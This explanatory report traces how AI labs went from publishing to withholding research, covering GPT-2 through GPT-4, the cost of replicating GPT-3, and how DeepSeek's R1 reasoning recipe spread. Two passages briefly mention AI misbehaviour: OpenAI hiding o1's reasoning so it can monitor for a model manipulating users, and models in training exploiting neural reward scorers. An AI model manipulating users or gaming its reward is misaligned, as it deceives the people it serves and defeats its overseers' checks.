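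The email became public because Musk sued. Fortune (2024) reported that his complaint accused OpenAI of having become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that he had known the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange does show that, but it also embarrassed the company. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that the company's openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic. The email supports that reading, since recruitment is the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing, but one short email can't show what every founder believed. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed telling a magazine that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

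In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It promised to share more research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less, although OpenAI did expect to need "substantial resources" for its mission and later raised much of that money by selling access to models.

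### GPT-2 and the staged release

The first large test came in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

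The idea behind GPT-2 was already public, since the model was a direct enlargement of an earlier one, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data. OpenAI also disclosed that the data came from eight million web pages, found through links on the forum Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. The announcement therefore revealed what the model could do, that enlargement worked, and enough of the method for a competent team to work out the rest. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the result, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

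OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. But OpenAI knew of no public release of a model as large as the full GPT-2. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built a similar model, Grover, and withheld its large versions. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. For about six months, groups that could have released a comparable model chose not to, although they had no obligation to withhold it.

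OpenAI used the interval to study the risk. Its partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated articles, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The final increase in size therefore added little to the danger of convincing fakes. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI trained a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered that rate too low to rely on. Still, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full weights, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported on 5 November. By then other developers had released larger models.

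Opinion divided at once. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, which its author felt had received little careful thought, without claiming to settle the question. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but doubted that it needed so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in the same article that the field would one day need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was making one because AI had none.

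Clark's defence of the delay as a rehearsal holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, because a rehearsal can be useful without a real danger. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, came to the same view. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the worry about releasing the weights misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing each level of ability in turn so that society can adjust. The absence of misuse is weak evidence either way. The model may have written too poorly to be worth misusing, or the delay may have helped, and we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019.

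### From scaling laws to Chinchilla

In January 2020 OpenAI published the scaling laws, which told readers that larger models would get better and also how to pay for them. Kaplan and colleagues worked out how a developer with a fixed amount of compute C should divide it between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$N\propto C^{0.73},\qquad D\propto C^{0.27}$$

The paper advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. It also advised stopping training well before the model has learned all it can, because the same compute brings more improvement in a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. The paper revealed that scaling works, and much of the method, to rivals deciding whether to spend millions on a single training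 run, before OpenAI had shown anyone GPT-3.

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues. The paper disclosed the model's size, number of layers, learning rate, batch size and mixture of training data. It also showed that a large enough model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without further training. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the finished dataset. In June it began to sell access over the internet, and gave three reasons for not releasing the model: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and the company could cut off customers who misused it. Publication also became slower, as OpenAI waited months after training GPT-3 to describe it, and DeepMind did the same with its model Gopher.

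DeepMind nevertheless published a valuable correction in March 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate:

$$N\propto C^{0.5},\qquad D\propto C^{0.5}$$

A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference from Kaplan's result partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually lower it during training, and the schedule works best when it ends with the training run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for runs of different lengths. This made short runs look worse than necessary, so extra data seemed less useful.

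To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to Gopher's 300 billion. It did better on nearly every test and, being smaller, took less compute to run. DeepMind did not release the weights or the dataset, but the lesson it published was simply to use about twenty training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had used fewer than two.

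Openness worked here much as its defenders would hope. OpenAI published a result that contained a mistake, and a competitor found it and published a correction, so everyone could stop wasting compute. A company that wanted to stay ahead or to slow the field down would have kept the correction to itself.

### GPT-4 and the end of the method section

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models. It confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback. OpenAI also published test scores and reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals learned that scaling still improved performance,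 but little about how OpenAI had done it.

All six publications revealed that a project existed. They differed in how much else they gave away.

| Model or result | Capabilities | That the approach works | Algorithmic insight | Training recipe | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all, with code | Cheap to reproduce |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Yes | Yes | Little that was new | In part, without training code or data | Small version only; full weights in November |
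| Scaling laws, January 2020 | As measured loss | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most settings, without code or full data | No |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most settings, without full data | No |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Almost none | No |

Sutskever gave the reasons in an interview with *The Verge* that month. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, he said, but he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past, because it would make no sense to open-source an AI that might become extremely powerful.

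It is hard to tell from what a company hides whether its motive is safety or profit. Anything that slows a rival protects revenue, and on Bostrom's argument it also protects the leader's freedom to pause. But some omissions fit one motive better. The safety case is strongest for withholding weights, because that makes it harder for strangers to misuse a model. A parameter count helps a competitor estimate what the model costs to run but doesn't help a spammer. Companies that fear copyright claims have a further reason to keep their training data secret. OpenAI's safety explanation is easier to believe for GPT-2, when it had no product to defend, than for what it withheld in 2023, when it had paying customers, although the GPT-2 announcement also brought it a great deal of attention.

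Critics of the GPT-4 report objected most to the lack of information about the model's training data. Ben Schmidt, of the AI company Nomic, argued that people need to know what a model was trained on before they can judge its biases and decide where not to use it. Without that information, outsiders also can't easily tell whether the training data included the questions on a test the model passes. These objections are strong, but meeting them doesn't require OpenAI to publish everything. A company could describe its data to independent auditors without making the details public, and OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to some third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

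Another defence of withholding research is that the public benefits from using AI and gains little from reading how it works. This is roughly what Sutskever meant by "Open" in 2016. In his 2026 principles, Altman promises to make general AI available to as many people as possible and to be transparent when OpenAI changes its operating principles, but he does not promise to publish research. The defence works for people who want a tool, but it doesn't address Musk's original worry about concentrated power, because a company that provides access can also withdraw it.

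### Closing at the front, opening behind it

Google followed OpenAI's example. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which combined Google's two main AI laboratories, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and added more rounds of approval. One researcher told the newspaper that he couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Staff also said the company was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini, Google's model, look worse than its competitors, which neither safety nor trade secrecy explains. The company replied that its new policies still allowed its teams to publish and contribute to the field.

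The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades developers on 100 points of disclosure about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens to their models after release. The researchers revised the questions and added companies between editions, so part of the fall reflects a harder test and a different set of developers. The score also combines disclosures that would help a rival with disclosures that would mainly help the public, such as usage figures.

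Other developers were meanwhile releasing much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 with a long report on its architecture and training. DeepSeek had trained the 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.8 million hours of processor time. A month later it released a reasoning model, R1, and explained how it had taught R1 to reason, while OpenAI was hiding the full reasoning of its own model from users. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025 and described the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that had kept its training stable. The phone maker Xiaomi published the weights and training methods of its MiMo models. The French company Mistral has released open-weight models since 2023, but it withholds the weights of some other models and sells access to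 them.

These companies publish their model weights and much of their training method, the two things OpenAI withheld most firmly after 2020. Most still describe their training text only in general terms, so an outsider can run the model and study the method but can't repeat the training exactly. A developer can therefore release its weights and still score poorly on the transparency index, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did.

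The motives for publishing look much like the ones Bostrom described. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought that DeepSeek's real protection was its team's accumulated skill, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. A follower also loses less by publishing than the leader does, because it has no lead to give away and needs to persuade customers and researchers to take it seriously.

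## How GPT-3 was reproduced

OpenAI published GPT-3's design in May 2020 but withheld the weights, so anyone who wanted a copy had to train one. Over the next two years, two groups tried to copy GPT-3 as closely as they could, and several others built models as good or better without trying to copy it, according to Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities.

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned to predict text, used all its parameters on every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He found thirteen such models by September 2022. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3 and two that were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. He read the published papers, consulted about thirty people, about seventeen of whom had worked on large language models, and entered dates, costs and team sizes in a database. Where developers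 had published no figure, he estimated one and gave a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

Cottier did this work in about 500 hours, mostly on his own. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some intervals span a factor of ten. He warns that the database is incomplete and that better sources may exist for some entries. He left out theft and leaks. Two people who worked on security at Anthropic couldn't name a real theft of a model, though a fully successful theft would go undetected.

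### Seven months or twenty-three

Seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had a better model, called Gopher. Researchers outside the large companies waited 23 months for Meta's OPT-175B, the first equally good model whose weights they could download.

Cottier dates the first GPT-3-like model to December 2020, for Gopher, but elsewhere writes that other developers produced such models "as early as May 2021". DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but didn't publish a paper about it until December 2021. The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, the first such model made public, in May 2021. So December 2020 is the right date for the first model, and May 2021 fits the first announcement. The May 2021 date is also less certain, because Cottier was only 50% confident that HyperCLOVA was as capable as GPT-3.

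By Cottier's count, DeepMind caught up with OpenAI seven months after GPT-3 was published, though public announcements made OpenAI's lead look like a year or more. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in about October 2019. If so, DeepMind finished its model fourteen months after OpenAI did.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Compared with GPT-3 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
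| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better | Withheld |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | About May 2021 | Possibly as good | Withheld |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | Similar | Withheld, with access over the internet |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | About July 2021 | Better | Withheld |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | Better | Withheld |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective | January 2022 | Worse | Public |
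| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar | On application |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | Similar | Public |

Only EleutherAI and Meta set out to replicate GPT-3, and only Meta succeeded. Its model, OPT-175B, scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across fourteen benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold for a replication. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, and Cottier guessed that about a thousand people would qualify. BLOOM was open to everyone, but it was a new model of similar ability rather than a copy of GPT-3. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

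Replicating GPT-3 was easier for a company with Meta's resources than the 23-month gap suggests. Meta's team produced the trained model in about 78 days, including 33 days of training, so it must have started roughly seventeen months after the GPT-3 paper came out. It then took another four months to publish. Other companies could probably have made a copy earlier but had little reason to, because a larger model, or one in Korean or Chinese, attracts more attention than a second GPT-3 and is easier to publish as new research.

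### Why the copy cost less

Meta spent far less than OpenAI on computing, according to Cottier's estimates.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the saving came from better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used its successor, the A100, which can reach 312 trillion. The A100 can also hold more than twice as much in memory, so a developer needs fewer chips to fit a large model. Cottier thought the A100 could be up to six times as efficient for this work, and by 2022 the two chips cost about the same to rent. Meta could also use published advice and free software for spreading a training run across many chips, which saved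 its engineers from having to work out the methods and write the software themselves.

The size of the saving is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-3 had cost. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda estimated that the final run would cost $4.6 million on the cheapest rented chips, slightly below the low end of Cottier's interval. With that figure, Meta's final run was less than three times cheaper than OpenAI's, rather than seven times. The total computing costs are even less certain, because Cottier assumed that a project of this kind spends about three times as much on computing overall as on its final run, with a range of two to five. The totals therefore don't show how many failed experiments Meta avoided by going second.

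A developer starting a few months later could have saved more by using DeepMind's Chinchilla results, which showed that GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of text it read. Hoffmann's team had fitted this formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it is trained on more text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the terms are about 0.06 and 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. Cottier looked for the combination of model size and text that needed the least compute to reach the same total loss, using the rule that training takes about 6ND operations. He got 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, which take about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of GPT-3's. A model that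 size is also much cheaper to run and easier to train. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on every task, but Chinchilla had beaten the much larger Gopher, which suggests that the method works reasonably well.

DeepMind published the formula in March 2022, after Meta had finished training. Meta's engineers could use nearly two years of improvements in chips and software, but not the formula, which would have cut the computing they needed by two-thirds.

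### Chips for most, conviction for Google

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for most groups that wanted to build a model like GPT-3 was getting enough compute, and the next was finding people who could use it. He estimated that a typical project spent about sixteen times as much on computing as on salaries, with an interval of three to eighty-one. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000. Salaries understate the difficulty of finding skilled people, since a university can't necessarily hire an experienced engineer even if it has the money.

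Expertise also determines how much compute a team needs to buy. Cottier used a simple model of the computing budget B:

$$B=\frac{K\,D}{U}\,Q\,p$$

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, and p is the rental price per operation if the chips worked at full speed. For GPT-3, Q times p came to about $0.8 million at 2022 prices. K is the project's total computing divided by the computing in the final run, so failed attempts raise it. D is now the fraction of the rental price that the team actually pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that it achieves.

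A leading laboratory might get the run nearly right first time (K = 2), own its chips (D = 0.3) and run them at half their peak speed (U = 0.5), and so spend about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and would spend about $8.6 million on the same model. Cottier concluded that four people with two years' experience between them could have reproduced GPT-3 on a budget of about $10 million, while only the top three to seven laboratories could have done it for $2 million. He was 70% confident that this was roughly right, although the cost model does not account for how long a project takes.

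EleutherAI's founders wanted to replicate GPT-3. The group had the experience but not the $10 million. CoreWeave, a new cloud company, lent them chips in return for help testing its equipment. They couldn't get enough chips for the full-sized model, so they settled for GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, who did most of the work on it, thought there was a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skill to reproduce GPT-3 and lacked only the hardware. Cottier suspected this was too optimistic, because a team that never attempts a full-sized run doesn't find out what would have gone wrong.

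GPT-2 had been much easier to copy. Graduate students at Brown University were among those who replicated it in 2019, using chips that Google lent to researchers for free. Shevlane, who studied the GPT-2 release for an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, spoke to one of the students, who thought that a high school student could do the same with Nvidia's published code and enough money.

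OpenAI disclosed at least as much about how it trained GPT-3 as it had about GPT-2, but no university group reproduced GPT-3 alone within two years. Compute is the obvious explanation, since GPT-2 had less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters, but a larger run also needs more engineering, and comparing only two models can't show how much each factor mattered. Some of the developers who matched GPT-2 also held their models back. AI21 Labs didn't think GPT-2 was dangerous enough to justify OpenAI's staged release, but it followed the same schedule with its own model out of respect for the people who had designed that schedule.

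Google and DeepMind lacked only the knowledge of how useful such models were and how predictably scaling improved them. DeepMind was closer to building one. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google took about eighteen months to surpass GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she wasn't sure it would have been a priority.

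This makes it hard to say exactly what secret OpenAI gave away. Kaplan and colleagues had published the scaling laws four months before the GPT-3 paper, so researchers at Google could already read that performance would keep improving as models grew. But GPT-3 showed executives what a larger model could do, which they could not have learned from a smooth curve of falling loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an online essay about GPT-3, acknowledges that its writer and most other observers were surprised that the gains continued at that size. Turc disagreed, and thought researchers in the field found GPT-3 impressive as engineering rather than surprising.

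OpenAI had tried to avoid attracting attention by writing the GPT-3 paper in a dull style and publishing no blog post with it. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak. Then in July 2020 people with early access posted examples of the model writing working software, and searches peaked within two weeks. Cottier believed that this excitement sped up other developers, but he couldn't tell whether it had changed any decision at DeepMind or Google, whose researchers may have heard about GPT-3 earlier.

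*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* argued in 2019 that the hard part of a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, not solving it. GPT-3 supports this in the case of DeepMind and Google, but EleutherAI's founders, who also knew from GPT-3 that the problem could be solved, still couldn't get enough chips.

### The diffusion cascade

In GPT-3's case, the diffusion cascade of tools, data and smaller models was under way before OpenAI published its paper. In September 2019 Nvidia released the code for Megatron, a model based heavily on GPT-2. Nvidia's researchers and their colleagues then extended the code to much larger models, and in April 2021 they published a paper on how to divide a training run among thousands of chips. OpenAI had never released the software it used to do this, so Nvidia's team had to solve the problem again. Others could then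 use Nvidia's solution, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on the code.

Without any funding, EleutherAI collected and published a large body of text called the Pile. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on a selection from it. EleutherAI also avoided a set of expensive experiments by basing its settings on those in the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thought this shortened its project by about a month. Meta released its own training code along with OPT-175B. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights throughout, but other groups gradually supplied most of what a competent team needed to train a replacement, except the chips.

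Cottier judged open-source training tools the most important part of the cascade, followed by details that accumulate in research papers. Datasets and smaller models ranked lower. Developers can learn exactly how the design works from a small model, but they still have to train the large one from scratch.

The cascade mainly helped developers who were behind the leading laboratories. Google and DeepMind had their own training software, and Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model would speed up the leading laboratories' later models by no more than a month. OpenAI could therefore have kept its code secret without slowing its closest rivals much, since they gained more from learning how well GPT-3 worked.

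OpenAI and DeepMind also slowed the cascade by waiting to publish. Cottier estimated that the GPT-3 paper came out four months later than necessary and the Gopher paper nine months later. He guessed that a laboratory needs about three months to test a model and write the paper, and subtracted that from the time between the end of training and publication, which was about seven months for GPT-3 and twelve for Gopher. If testing takes longer than he guessed, both estimates are too high. The date Gopher's training ended comes from DeepMind's documentation, but the date for GPT-3 is another guess.

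An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper partly because of worries about AGI, and added, "But it's months, it doesn't really count." The same person said the wait had been nerve-racking because another group might have published first. If Cottier's date is right, GPT-3 had been finished for about three months when OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020, so the company gave competitors the argument for building such a model while delaying news of the model itself. Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed diffusion significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

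### If OpenAI had said nothing

The effect of a longer silence would have depended on how soon somebody else reached the same result. Cottier estimated six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. He began by making three separate estimates of when people who followed the field would have expected a model that used as much compute as GPT-3.

For one of them he extended several trend lines through the compute used to train earlier AI systems. They gave dates between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3 actually appeared, and their weighted average was about 25 months. But an average trend predicts a typical large system, whereas GPT-3 was the largest language model anyone had trained. He therefore also looked at systems well above the trend, which often used ten times as much compute as it predicted. On that basis a model of GPT-3's size was due only two months later. Finally, he had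 the opinion of a researcher who thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. He weighted the three answers by how much he trusted them:

$$0.3\times 25+0.5\times 2+0.2\times 12\approx 11\text{ months}$$

He then used his judgement to lower the estimate from eleven months to six, because Turc hadn't found GPT-3 very surprising and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018, which the trend lines didn't fully reflect. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

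The arithmetic is less informative than it looks. Equal weights would have given thirteen months instead of eleven, and the final reduction to six doesn't come from a formula. A compute trend also describes developers' past spending, while the question here is when a particular company would have decided to spend more.

Cottier's six-month estimate is also hard to reconcile with Gopher. DeepMind started early, had ample resources and was spurred on by GPT-3, but it still needed seven months from the GPT-3 paper's publication. Without GPT-3 it would presumably have taken longer. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work by six months, and adding those to the seven gives about thirteen. His estimate makes more sense if the other group only had to discover the scaling laws, which he also allowed to count, since that takes much less computing than training the model. For a finished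 model of GPT-3's ability, closer to a year seems more likely, which is still well within his interval.

Nobody outside OpenAI announced a GPT-3-like model for a year, and then several appeared within months of one another. A capable team could build one in less than a year, so the timing also suggests that most of these projects began after their developers had heard about GPT-3. Another laboratory may have nearly finished a similar model in May 2020 and dropped its plans to publish when OpenAI published first. Cottier thought this less than 50% likely, because such a laboratory would probably have improved its model a little and published within six months, and none did.

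His estimate also assumes that OpenAI withholds two papers and everything else stays the same. The transformer, GPT-2 and Nvidia's training code would all still have been public, and a rival would only have had to decide to build something much larger. The estimate doesn't show how long OpenAI's lead would have lasted if Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, or if every laboratory had been as secretive as Yudkowsky wanted.

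## How abilities spread from closed models

OpenAI published GPT-3's design, which other developers could work from, but kept GPT-4's secret. Abilities can still spread from a closed model, because rivals can test the product, employees may leave the company, and other developers can use the model's answers as training text.

### What o1 gave away

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1. Such a model writes out its working, which is called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high school students. With one attempt per problem, the earlier model GPT-4o solved about 9%, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, solved 74%.

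OpenAI didn't describe o1's training algorithm or data. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users only a summary. Customers still paid for the hidden tokens, which annoyed Willison (*Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*), but they could see from the bill how much reasoning the model had done.

OpenAI gave safety and commercial reasons for hiding the reasoning. It wanted to be able to check the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. Those checks work only if developers don't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI didn't want to show customers unedited reasoning. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a factor.

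Rivals could nevertheless learn a lot from the announcement. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. Two graphs showed accuracy rising smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI also published several example chains of thought from o1-preview. A competitor therefore knew which general approach worked, that more computation would improve results, and what successful reasoning looked like. It still needed a strong base model, a large stock of problems with checkable answers, and a training method that remained stable over thousands of steps.

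### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained it from V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek's V3 trained only to predict text.

They gave the model a question and had it write 16 answers. A program then checked each one, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running computer code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a separate reward for putting the working and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scored each answer against the rest of its group:

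$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely, but limits how far one update can move the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the developer needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

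An older and more common algorithm trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. DeepSeek saved memory and computing power by leaving out this second network. The team also avoided using a neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find answers that such a network scores higher than they deserve.

The first result was R1-Zero, which learned without any human examples of reasoning. Training took 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the model wrote more than five million answers in total. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so the team built R1 in several stages that combined reinforcement learning with training on readable examples.

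R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had reported 77.3% for o1 on GPQA. The abstract of the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* claims performance comparable to o1's December 2024 release, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks. Each company ran its own tests, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much, but R1 clearly performed at about the same level as o1.

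A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the *Nature* paper's supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Running a research company costs much more than this training did, but turning an ordinary language model into a reasoning model cost about a twentieth as much as the base model. DeepSeek already had nearly everything that was expensive, much as Google and DeepMind did before GPT-3.

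o1's contribution is harder to judge. DeepSeek had published its training algorithm in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, so it was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes both Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek's model as following an approach that o1 pioneered. o1 may have persuaded both companies to spend more on an idea they already had. Or perhaps the idea was ready to be developed, and they would have built similar models a little later without o1. The two models were released at nearly the same time, which fits both explanations.

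By publishing R1, DeepSeek also weakened OpenAI's protection against other developers. R1 shows its reasoning in full and anyone can download its weights, so developers no longer had to get examples of machine reasoning from OpenAI. By September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

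### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. The base model may therefore have picked up some knowledge from them indirectly. The researchers deny adding such text on purpose in the final phase of training.

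DeepSeek's researchers also told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Sun found this as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure. But results from other laboratories that had tried the recipe suggested that it worked well enough without copied examples.

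Those attempts show that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's reasoning, but not that it never used any. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because DeepSeek hasn't released its training data. For the feasibility of secrecy, however, it matters more that DeepSeek didn't need the reasoning. If the published recipe works by itself, OpenAI could have blocked every attempt at copying and still faced a competitor with a similar model.

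### When researchers leave

A product shows outsiders that a method works, but someone who helped build it also knows which methods failed. If that person changes jobs, the new employer can ask which settings matter, which apparent improvements disappear at larger scale, and how to spot early trouble in a training run. The employer still has to provide chips, data, software and enough colleagues to act on the advice.

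Anthropic is the clearest case of a whole team taking this knowledge elsewhere. Besides Amodei, its founders included Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers. Much of what they knew was already in print, but very few people had trained a model of that size. By the end of 2021, its first year, Anthropic was publishing research on its own 52-billion-parameter model. The founders had to raise money and buy computing power again, but they could skip the period of doubt about whether scaling would work.

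Knowledge of reasoning models has spread in the same way. In 2025 Meta recruited Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, along with several of his former colleagues. The author list of the R1 paper (Guo and colleagues) marks those who had already left DeepSeek, and one of them, Fuli Luo, went on to lead work on Xiaomi's MiMo models. These moves don't show which ideas each person brought, and companies also hire good researchers for their future work. But as laboratories publish less, recruits who know their unpublished methods become more valuable.

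Contract law affects how quickly researchers can move between laboratories. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for some period after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce these clauses except in a few situations, such as the sale of a business. A researcher there can resign from one laboratory and start at another the following week. English courts will enforce non-competes that are no broader than the employer reasonably needs, so DeepMind can use them in London.

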